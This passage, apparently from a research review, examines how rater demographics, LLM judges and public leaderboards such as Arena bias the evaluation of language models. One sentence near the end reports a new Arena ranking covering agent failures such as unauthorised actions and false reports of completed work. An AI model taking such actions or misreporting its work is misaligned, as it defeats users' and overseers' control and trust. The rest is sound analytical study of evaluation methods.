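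The two findings may be compatible. Advice forums are full of comments by people who mention their own experience, so a model could learn a good deal about personal introductions from upvotes. Few comparisons bear on whether love is greater than freedom, and where the raters provide little evidence, the base model's leanings would remain. If that explanation is right, raters matter most on the subjects they were asked about. Both the raters and the base model could affect how a reward model treats dialect. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference data, and Elle found that base models process the dialect differently before any rater is involved.

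Testing the raters' own influence requires keeping the base model the same and changing the raters. When Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on women's and men's ratings, the models differed modestly on the qualities those raters had judged. Researchers at Stanford ran a small experiment to test whether raters' traits could also pass into a model through conversations unrelated to those traits. They trained four copies of a very small language model on choices by PRISM raters from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, with about 600 comparisons per country. They used only conversations in which nobody had asked the raters to discuss values or controversial subjects.

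The copies trained on American and British choices differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks, but only 3 of 22 features differed reliably. A classifier used to tell their writing apart was right 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. On international opinion surveys, no copy matched its own raters' country reliably better than it matched the others. All four came closest to American and British opinion, including the two trained on Chilean and Mexican choices.

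The experiment used too little data and too small a model to rule out that such traits pass through in larger systems. It also trained the language models directly, without a reward model. But it gives another reason to distrust inferences about who the raters are, because an auditor would have guessed that the Chilean raters were American or British.

### Why held-out accuracy misses these problems

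The earlier algebra showed that a bias shared by all the raters can raise a reward model's accuracy on held-out choices. The same test can miss a bias that only most of them share. Suppose 80 per cent of the rater pool belongs to one group and 20 per cent to another, and the groups choose the same answer in 70 per cent of pairs. A reward model that always sides with the larger group agrees with the smaller group 70 per cent of the time, so its held-out accuracy is 94 per cent. For a target population split evenly between the groups, the model's accuracy is only 85 per cent. The developer can't discover this from the held-out data, which has the same 80–20 mix and doesn't record who chose what.

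Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gap. A reward model gets the same credit for scoring A slightly above B as for scoring it far above, although the gap determines how often the trained language model produces B. And the developer measures accuracy before training the language model.

Held-out choices also seldom include the comparisons that the audits had to construct, such as the same answer in two dialects or the same request from a man and a woman. Public benchmarks have a similar gap. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. Models with higher scores were also more accurate on safety and ethics questions that had agreed answers (a correlation of 0.80), and they tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was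 −0.37. With only 24 models, this negative correlation could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that a better score means less gender bias. A single bias score can also hide these differences, because some leading models avoided racial stereotypes but favoured gender ones, and the two nearly cancelled in the total.

Kumar and colleagues tried to fix this problem by adding copies of each training comparison with random introductions in front of both answers, while keeping the original verdict. The reward model's scores then depended far less on whether an answer was attributed to "a woman" or "a man". The model's accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could not have told the repaired model from the biased one.

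## LLM judges checked against human labels

Developers adopted LLM judges partly because Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put the agreement between MT-Bench raters at only 63 per cent. A judge can reach that level by recognising good answers as well as a rater does, or by reproducing the raters' tastes.

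### How bias enters a validation

Suppose the company with thirty raters wants to replace them with an LLM judge, and checks the judge's verdicts against human labels on a sample of answers. Bias or error can enter when the company picks the sample, adds worked examples to the judge's instructions, or combines the human labels into one label per answer.

The choice of answers affects how reliable a judge appears, because some comparisons are easy. Feng and colleagues built two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. Six models, ranging from strong to weak, wrote one set, and a single capable model wrote the other. When judges saw each pair in both orders, they contradicted themselves about 200 per cent more often on the answers from the single model. A company that validates its judge on answers from strong and weak models, then uses it to pick the best of several drafts by one model,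 will overestimate the judge's reliability.

Worked examples in the prompt can shift the judge's verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a small Llama model that judged whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones. With two examples of acceptance and two of rejection, the model accepted about 55 per cent of the answers in one dataset, close to the 56.5 per cent in the human labels. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86 per cent of the same answers. Three rejections and one acceptance had almost no effect. Only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and it also covered a different mix of questions. The pattern was similar in a second dataset.

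The human labels in that comparison depended partly on a language model. Two people labelled 200 answers and disagreed on 30, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke the ties by siding with the more lenient person. If it had rejected those 30 answers instead, the "human" acceptance rate would have been 41.5 per cent, and the judge with balanced examples would have looked about 14 points too lenient. Ahmad and colleagues correctly point out that lenient tiebreaks make their main effect look smaller, but the apparent match between the balanced judge and people also depends on those tiebreaks.

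Researchers can avoid breaking ties by dropping the answers on which raters disagree. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues did this in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) to get a rough measure of quality, and kept 266 of 400 pairs. Doing the same in a validation would be riskier, because the judge would not be tested on those answers.

A developer can also adjust a judge to match human labels more closely. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they usually agreed on about 86 per cent of the attribute comparisons, though on only 64 per cent of those about factual accuracy. Much of their disagreement therefore seemed to come from how heavily they weighted each attribute. The researchers kept the attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels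 in each of 17 datasets, which raised average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent.

Teaching a judge to copy human labels improves it only if the labels are good. Longer answers tended to win in one of the datasets and lose in another, so the same procedure could teach a judge to reward length or penalise it, depending on the dataset.

### What an agreement figure leaves out

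The simplest way to report a match is the percentage of answers on which the judge and the raters agree. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both sides gave their verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. Suppose the raters' majority and the judge each sort 100 answers into acceptable and unacceptable:

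| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters accept | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Raters reject | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If an LLM judge and a human rater each accept 80 of 100 answers, and they agree on 80, their raw agreement is 80 per cent. Chance alone would produce 68 per cent agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. With the same raw agreement, kappa would be 0.60 if each had accepted half of the answers.

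Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement caused by shared bias. If 15 of the 70 answers that both the LLM judge and the human raters accept contain an error that both missed, kappa is still 0.38.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) corrected for chance agreement in a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the judges' verdicts matched the human label 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The correction lowered each judge's agreement figure by 33.8 to 41.3 points.

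Chance probably explains only part of that drop. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or a tie), and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third. At that rate, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. This is most likely because their percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappas include them. If so, the kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65 per cent agreement, and ties would account for about 20 of the 37 points and chance for about 17. On RewardBench, where one answer is always the designated winner, the average drop was only about 10 points.

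The choice of labels made a larger difference. JudgeBench, a third test, records which answer is objectively correct, and the judges' kappas on it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Between GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.4 (2026), kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. A company with only MT-Bench's preference labels would have seen no reason to upgrade. Noise in the human labels may explain part of the small gain on MT-Bench, since no judge can match raters closely if they don't match one another. The raters may also have rewarded things other than correctness.

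Developers also report repeatability, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a near-perfect repeatability of 0.992. But when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in the same position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and favoured one position 62.5 per cent of the time. None of the other judges tested on both measures combined such high repeatability with such a strong position bias, and the best of them had almost no position bias. Repeatability was high partly because the researchers used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output each time.

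A developer can detect a judge's position bias without human labels by swapping the order of the answers. A preference that the judge shares with the human raters is harder to detect, because it persists when the answers are swapped or the comparison is repeated.

### Severity and halo

Two judges can correlate equally well with human scores even if one gives much lower marks. In a preregistered study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it.

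A judge's severity doesn't affect which of two answers wins if the judge deducts the same amount from both, but it matters when a score has to reach a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from one of Amazon's models. Correcting the model's average offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced that share to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent then passed on the model's scores despite failing on the human ones.

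These human scores are a weak standard, since they came from commercial marking sites that don't identify their raters. A set of English essays, each marked by two trained raters, supports the main finding. The raters' average marks differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient of 11 LLM judges was 15 to 33 per cent. Eleven judges will spread further than two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was also 8 to 15 times that implied by the two raters' marks.

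An LLM judge's severity can change when the model is updated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same Brazilian essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched judges halfway through a year could mistake such a drop for a decline in the chatbot being tested.

Sunkavalli also measured halo, the tendency for a general impression to influence marks for separate qualities. For example, an elegantly written essay might get too high a mark for its argument. His planned comparison suggested that judges showed more halo than trained raters, but the judges had marked Brazilian essays and the raters English ones. When he had judges mark the same English essays as the raters, the judges showed less halo. On one set, the typical judge's halo score was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. He added this check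 after seeing the first result, and he regards the question as unresolved.

### Whose judgements a judge reproduces

Agreement with an average rater doesn't show how well a judge represents particular groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models. The models used five-point scales to rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were. The human ratings came from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues had used to test whether demographic traits predict individual ratings.

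The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, four men and four women gave the same comment the same average rating, but the women were much more divided. Two men chose the second point on the scale and two chose the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one chose the third and one chose the highest.

To measure such differences, they used the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and calculates how much has to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. For distributions p and q on a scale with K points, it is

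$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j \right|$$

To match the women's ratings, half of the men's ratings would have to move down one step and a quarter would have to move up two, so the distance is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) = 1. Dividing this by 4, the largest possible distance on this scale, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.75.

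Without demographic instructions, all of the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones (those further trained to follow requests) matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. On average, similarity to White raters exceeded similarity to Black raters by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The smaller gap is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step further from Black raters' views. With the three tasks pooled, every model was also closest to college-educated raters. The models matched men and women about equally well.

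If the company's own raters are mostly White graduates, a judge with this default will match them well. The company may then conclude that the judge matches people in general.

Telling the judge whose view to take, for instance by adding "you are Black" to its instructions, improved the match with every group in base models but not in instruction-tuned models, which most developers use. In those, naming White raters or men improved the match slightly, while naming Black raters, Asian raters or women made it worse. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women.

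The table shows why. It gives average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, for instruction-tuned models.

| Group named in the prompt | How far the group's ratings differ from the overall average | How far the prompt moved the judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

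The women in these data found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the judges' ratings rose when the prompt named women, as though women were more easily offended. For Black raters, the prompt exaggerated a real difference by about half. On politeness, the judges started well below the human average, so almost any increase improved the match. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, yet naming them raised the judges' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts activate stereotypes.

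The human data are thin. Each text had about six ratings on average, so a group's "distribution" for a text may consist of one or two people. Groups with fewer raters also tend to have more jagged distributions, which are harder to match. When the researchers equalised the number of raters, the racial groups stayed in the same order for instruction-tuned models and for most base models, but the gaps shrank. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers tested none of the leading commercial models, so the results may not apply to the judges that large developers use.

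### When judges agree with one another

Companies often run several LLM judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of quality. But like human raters, the judges may agree because they share biases. This is likely for LLM judges because developers train most language models on overlapping text with similar methods.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how judges agree with one another and with people. In part of their data, three human raters and five LLM judges scored each answer to a set of everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between pairs.

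| What they scored | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Person with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On the first two scales, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. On task quality, which measures whether an answer met verifiable requirements, the judges' agreement with people reached 88 per cent of the level among people. Task quality was the only scale the researchers counted as objective, so the contrast between objective and subjective scales rests on a single example. Counting hallucination as subjective is also debatable, since a person could in principle look up whether a claim is made up.

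Averaging three raters removes some of their noise, so a judge will correlate better with the average than with any one of them. On task quality, the judges' correlation with the average was 0.52, while the correlation between individual people was 0.47. Comparing these two figures is a common shortcut, but it would have changed the result by making the judges appear to outperform humans. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out one rater and comparing both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

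They used the same method to test panels of judges. They report the results as angles, which are converted here to approximate correlations. For linguistic acceptability, a single judge correlated 0.25 with the two raters' average, a panel of five correlated 0.38, and the left-out rater correlated 0.43. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40. For hallucinations, the panel's limit was 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the left-out rater. For task quality, two judges were enough to match a person.

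The shortfall for large panels is therefore small, but it comes from comparing a whole panel with one person. Adding people would also reduce noise and could bring in views that all the judges lack. A company that knows only how much the judges agree with each other can't tell how far they are from people, because the figures for linguistic acceptability and hallucinations would look just as reassuring if the judges matched people perfectly.

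### Judges that are related to the model they score

A judge may favour answers written by itself or a related model. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from those families, without letting any model judge its own output. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflected how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. By this measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased (0.160) and the Yi judge looked unbiased (−0.004).

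The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 of the available support, while the other judges gave them 0.544. Yi's answers got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both families received a bonus of about 7.6 percentage points from their own judge, and the average bonus across the four families was 6.7 points. When Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts on a subset of the pairs as a control for quality, the effect did not shrink.

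Familiarity may partly explain why judges favour text from their own model family. Such text was more predictable to them, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, but it is consistent with judges rewarding a familiar style.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a similar effect in recent commercial models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 positions. Showing the models' names slightly reduced the average bias, so the judges were probably responding to style or content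 rather than to the names.

Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97, but this was close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average and no answer can rank higher than first.

Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study can't show whether any particular model overrated itself. As a group, though, the eight models must have overrated themselves, because the average position in any correct ranking of eight answers is 4.5, and the models' win rates imply that they ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

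*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family on health questions in Indian languages, so the effect doesn't appear everywhere. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overstated it. Those studies typically took questions that the judge had answered badly and counted how often it still preferred its own answer. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising the solution, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. They count the judge's preference as bias only if it chooses its own bad answer more often than the substitute.

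With this control, most of the apparent bias disappeared. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B had chosen its own inferior answers 39.1 per cent of the time, but only 6.8 points of that remained. On a reading test, the same model favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own. Across nine datasets and 16 models, uncertainty accounted for about 90 per cent of the measured effect on average, and roughly half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The models tested were mostly older, and in the Qwen 2.5 family the remaining bias was larger in the bigger models. On the open-ended requests, it was about zero for the smallest ones and 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion parameters.

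Difficulty judging the questions can't easily explain the results from the eight commercial models. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own near the middle on average, but even the models with the weakest answers ranked those answers higher than the other models did. A judge might still favour its own answer because it makes the same factual error when judging as when answering, rather than because the answer is its own. Either way, a developer who uses a model to judge its own answers has a problem, because the judge passes the model's errors.

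Preference leakage is a related problem that begins in training. Suppose a start-up trains a small model on sample answers written by GPT-5.6, then uses GPT-5.6 to compare that model with a competitor's. The small model writes its own answers in the comparison, but it has learned to write like the judge. If judges reward a familiar style, the start-up's model gets an advantage that its users may not care about. Neither the study of open families nor the one of commercial models included a model trained this way, so the size of that advantage can't be taken from either. The start-up could estimate it by having unrelated judges score the same answers and comparing their scores with GPT-5.6's.

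The usual check against human labels can easily miss these effects. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80 per cent of pairs without a related model but on only 60 per cent of pairs with one. If pairs with a related model make up a tenth of the sample, overall agreement is still 78 per cent. To detect the bias, a developer has to report agreement separately for the two kinds of pairs.

### Could judges be less biased than raters?

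When a judge and a rater disagree, the rater may be wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that paid raters missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, the best judges did very well when the labels recorded which answer was correct, so their weaker agreement with people on MT-Bench may partly reflect faults in the human labels. Feng and colleagues also report that human raters contradicted themselves on about a third of hard comparisons, while the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did so on nearly a quarter. In Sunkavalli's later check, judges mostly showed a weaker halo effect than trained raters.

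This evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that judges are sometimes less biased than human raters. A judge can be consistent and still be biased, and no crowd raters took the correctness test alongside the judges. Evidence about particular biases also conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdicts of any of their 21 judges. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, though the longer answers may have been more complete.

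A direct test would give crowd raters and judges the same pairs of answers, with an error planted in one answer of each pair. Researchers would write every answer in a confident and a cautious version, then see how far tone changes the verdicts. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Picks the correct answer when it sounds confident | Picks the correct answer when the faulty one sounds confident |
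|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 85% | 55% |
| LLM judge | 80% | 75% |

Here the judge would be less biased by tone and more accurate overall, at 77.5 per cent against 70 if the two kinds of pair were equally common. But a validation that treated the raters' choices as correct would mark the judge wrong each time it detected a fault they had missed. The researchers would have to repeat the test for other biases, including position and model family, since a judge that ignores tone may still favour answers from related models.

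Researchers can't plant errors in answers to questions of taste or value, but on these questions a judge could still represent the target population better than a skewed pool of raters does. To show that, researchers would need ratings from a representative sample of the population, with enough people in each group to record how its members differ. They could then use the earth mover's distance to test whether the judge's ratings or the rater pool's are closer to each group's.

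## Whose preferences a public leaderboard ranks

A public preference leaderboard ranks models by the votes of whoever visits the site, whereas a developer who checks an LLM judge against human ratings can choose the raters. The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. The company that runs it reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

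### How a vote becomes a rank

Visitors to Arena compare two anonymous answers to a request of their own. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking, that anyone may take part, and that people can vote as often as they like. Arena reports its Bradley-Terry scores on the scale that chess players use:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

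On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard from 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, the second model had 1,520 and the tenth had 1,501. By the formula, the leader would win about 51 per cent of votes against the second model and 54 per cent against the tenth. With margins this small, voters with slightly different tastes could put the top ten in a different order.

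Arena filters votes before it calculates the models' scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10 per cent of votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These filters target repetitive, unblinded and arbitrary votes, but they don't exclude careful voters with unusual tastes.

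The mix of votes also changes. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. These chats involve more coding and longer, harder requests than the rest. A model can therefore move on the leaderboard because the mix of requests has changed, not only because voters' standards have risen.

### Who the voters are

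Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's data come from people who chose both to use the site and to vote. The ranking also depends on how often each person votes. If 1,000 occasional visitors vote once each and 20 enthusiasts vote 100 times each, the enthusiasts supply two thirds of the votes.

Outsiders can't check how far this happens. Arena's *Privacy Policy* lists personal details that include a user's age, location, account details, device, network address, prompts and votes, but not gender, ethnicity or politics. Arena shares some of its votes with researchers, along with the prompts and model names. A large 2025 release doesn't identify the voters, so researchers who use it can't tell whether 100 votes came from 100 people or one, and they can't reweight the votes to match a population.

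Arena's open format has an advantage over many studies with paid raters. Visitors ask about things they want to know, so they can judge better than a stranger whether an answer was what they needed. But the same visitors also determine which questions the models are tested on. If programmers are overrepresented, the ranking will lean towards models that are good at programming, even if programmers and everyone else agree about which answers are better.

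### The same contest with a recruited sample

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, built HUMAINE, a leaderboard whose raters' backgrounds are known. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and filled quotas for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and talked for at least three turns with two anonymous models, which received the same messages. The researchers evaluated 28 models and paid participants £9 an hour.

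Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions. Four covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was about the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and gives each AI model an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They then weighted the results to match the census.

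Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Among the other models, rank depended more on voters' age than on their politics or ethnicity.

| Groups compared | Average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants. A leaderboard with mostly young voters would therefore have ranked Magistral higher than the general population would.

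Some movement in rank is bound to be chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, which is enough to estimate a win rate to within about 8 percentage points. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so they could easily change places. The statistical model reduces this noise by pulling the groups' results towards the average, but some of the shifts by politics and ethnicity may still be noise. Chance is less likely to explain the shift by age, which is about twice as large although the groups were of similar size.

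It is less clear that age changes people's taste in answers. Participants chose their own topics, so younger people may have asked about different things that Magistral handled better. To separate the effects of taste and topic, researchers would have to show people of different ages the same conversations.

Participants declared a tie 65 per cent of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 per cent when asked to choose an overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, but most conversations also gave participants little to judge by. More than 70 per cent were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking. People can choose a winner after such a conversation without learning anything about how the models respond to dangerous requests. A leaderboard based on overall votes is therefore likely to be deficient as a measure of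 safety, whoever the voters are. In October 2026, Arena added a separate ranking that covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work in sessions where models act as agents.

Three employees of Prolific, the company that supplied the participants and sells access to them, wrote the HUMAINE study. They have a commercial interest in finding that recruited samples are better than volunteers, but they have published the data, so others can check the analysis. The sample is also limited to British and American people who do paid online studies, and its quotas did not cover gender, education or income.

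The study also doesn't isolate the effect of who votes on Arena. Its ranking can be roughly compared with one that other researchers fitted to Arena votes from April to July 2025, about the same period. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both. But DeepSeek V3 came second in HUMAINE, ahead of Grok 4, and outside the top ten in the Arena ranking, where Grok 4 came third. Differences between the voters may explain that reversal, but so may the longer conversations in HUMAINE or the many languages on Arena.

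### Votes in 116 languages

That Arena ranking comes from *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 89,193 votes that picked a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and concluded that a single worldwide ranking hides groups whose preferences are internally consistent but conflict with one another.

The paper's first piece of evidence is that votes cancel out. If 64 people prefer A to B and 36 prefer B, the 36 votes for B offset 36 of those for A, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. The abstract gives the share of decisive votes that cancel as "nearly two-thirds", but the text puts it at 72.28 per cent. That is about what one would get if the typical pair of models split the vote 64 to 36, so even the higher figure is less dramatic than it sounds. If everyone had tossed a coin, about 90 per cent of the votes would have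 cancelled, assuming that the votes were spread evenly over the pairs.

The fact that votes cancel out doesn't show why voters disagreed. A 64–36 split could come from 64 people who always prefer A and 36 who always prefer B, or equally from 100 people with the same tastes who each choose A 64 per cent of the time because A's answers are usually, but not always, better. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish differences between voters from inconsistency in each voter's choices, because the data don't identify voters.

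They also report that the top 50 models are "statistically indistinguishable", because the first would beat the fiftieth only 53 per cent of the time. That figure seems to come from a slip in converting scores to probabilities. They write that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, as on the usual chess scale, but in their conversion table it means only a 73 per cent chance of winning. On the usual scale, the first model's 50-point lead over the fiftieth would give it a 57 per cent chance. Even if 53 per cent were correct, enough votes could distinguish it from an even split.

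Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings for languages, language families, types of task and combinations of these. The top five models in the worldwide ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok 4 ranked third worldwide but last of the 52 models among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

Such a fall may have causes other than taste. Grok 4 might write worse Arabic than its rivals, and then even voters who agree entirely about what makes a good answer would rank it differently in Arabic and English. Arabic speakers might also ask for different things, such as more translation and less code. Either would be a good reason for an Arabic speaker to consult the Arabic ranking, but neither would mean that Arabic speakers value different qualities in an answer.

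The rankings for small groups may also be mostly noise, because Moondra and colleagues accepted any group with at least 50 votes. With 52 models, a group that small has fewer votes than scores to estimate. Even if all 50 votes were coin tosses between randomly chosen models, some ranking could match nearly all of them. In the votes on Italian creative writing, one version of Llama 4 beats GPT-4.1 Mini, and OpenAI's o3 beats an Amazon model. The formula puts all four in a single order, even though no vote compares a model from the first pair with one from the second.

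Moondra and colleagues tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so a small group's ranking should match its votes closely. They also found that randomly chosen groups of votes produced much less decisive rankings than votes grouped by language. That would be good evidence of real differences if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

The researchers propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set predicts its winner with enough confidence. Five rankings covered over 96 per cent of votes, compared with 21 per cent for the worldwide ranking at the same threshold. The researchers infer that nearly all users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

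A set of rankings can cover all of the votes without reflecting real clusters of voters. If one ranking lists the models alphabetically with enormous gaps between their scores, and another lists them in reverse, every vote for a winner agrees with one of the two, even though neither describes anybody's preferences. To show that the clusters are real, the researchers would have to assign voters to clusters using some of their votes and then predict the rest.

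In a cleaner test of taste, people fluent in both Arabic and English would judge the same answers in both languages, after careful translation. If Grok 4's rank recovered in English, the quality of its Arabic would be the likely cause of the drop.

### One score for everyone

Voters' preferences differ even within one language. Fradkin and colleagues used 115,396 English-language comparisons from Arena to estimate how much people value accuracy (as scored by a language model), length, tables and other features of an answer. Accuracy was the most valued feature, but people varied widely in how much weight they gave it and in their taste for style. For 53 per cent of simulated users, the best single model differed from the average user's best model.

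These predictions come from a statistical model that assumes tastes follow particular distributions, so the exact figure is uncertain. They still count against the suggestion by Moondra and colleagues that votes become fairly uniform after accounting for language. They also mean a leaderboard's top model can be wrong for most people even if it is the best choice on average.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked whether one score per model describes even the combined votes. If it does, two models' results against other models should predict how often one of the two beats the other.

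In about 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, these predictions were off for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7 per cent of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. To measure the effect in general, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score difference by a number k for each kind of relationship:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

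For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70 per cent becomes 76 per cent. Newer votes from 2025 showed a similar pattern.

A likely reason is that near-copies of a model give almost the same answer, so voters compare them on the few details that differ and the better one wins more consistently. A choice between unrelated models depends more on taste. But Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out that differences between voters cause the pattern.

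Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 points, because about 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models. The single score therefore summarises Arena's votes reasonably well, but a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

### Private testing

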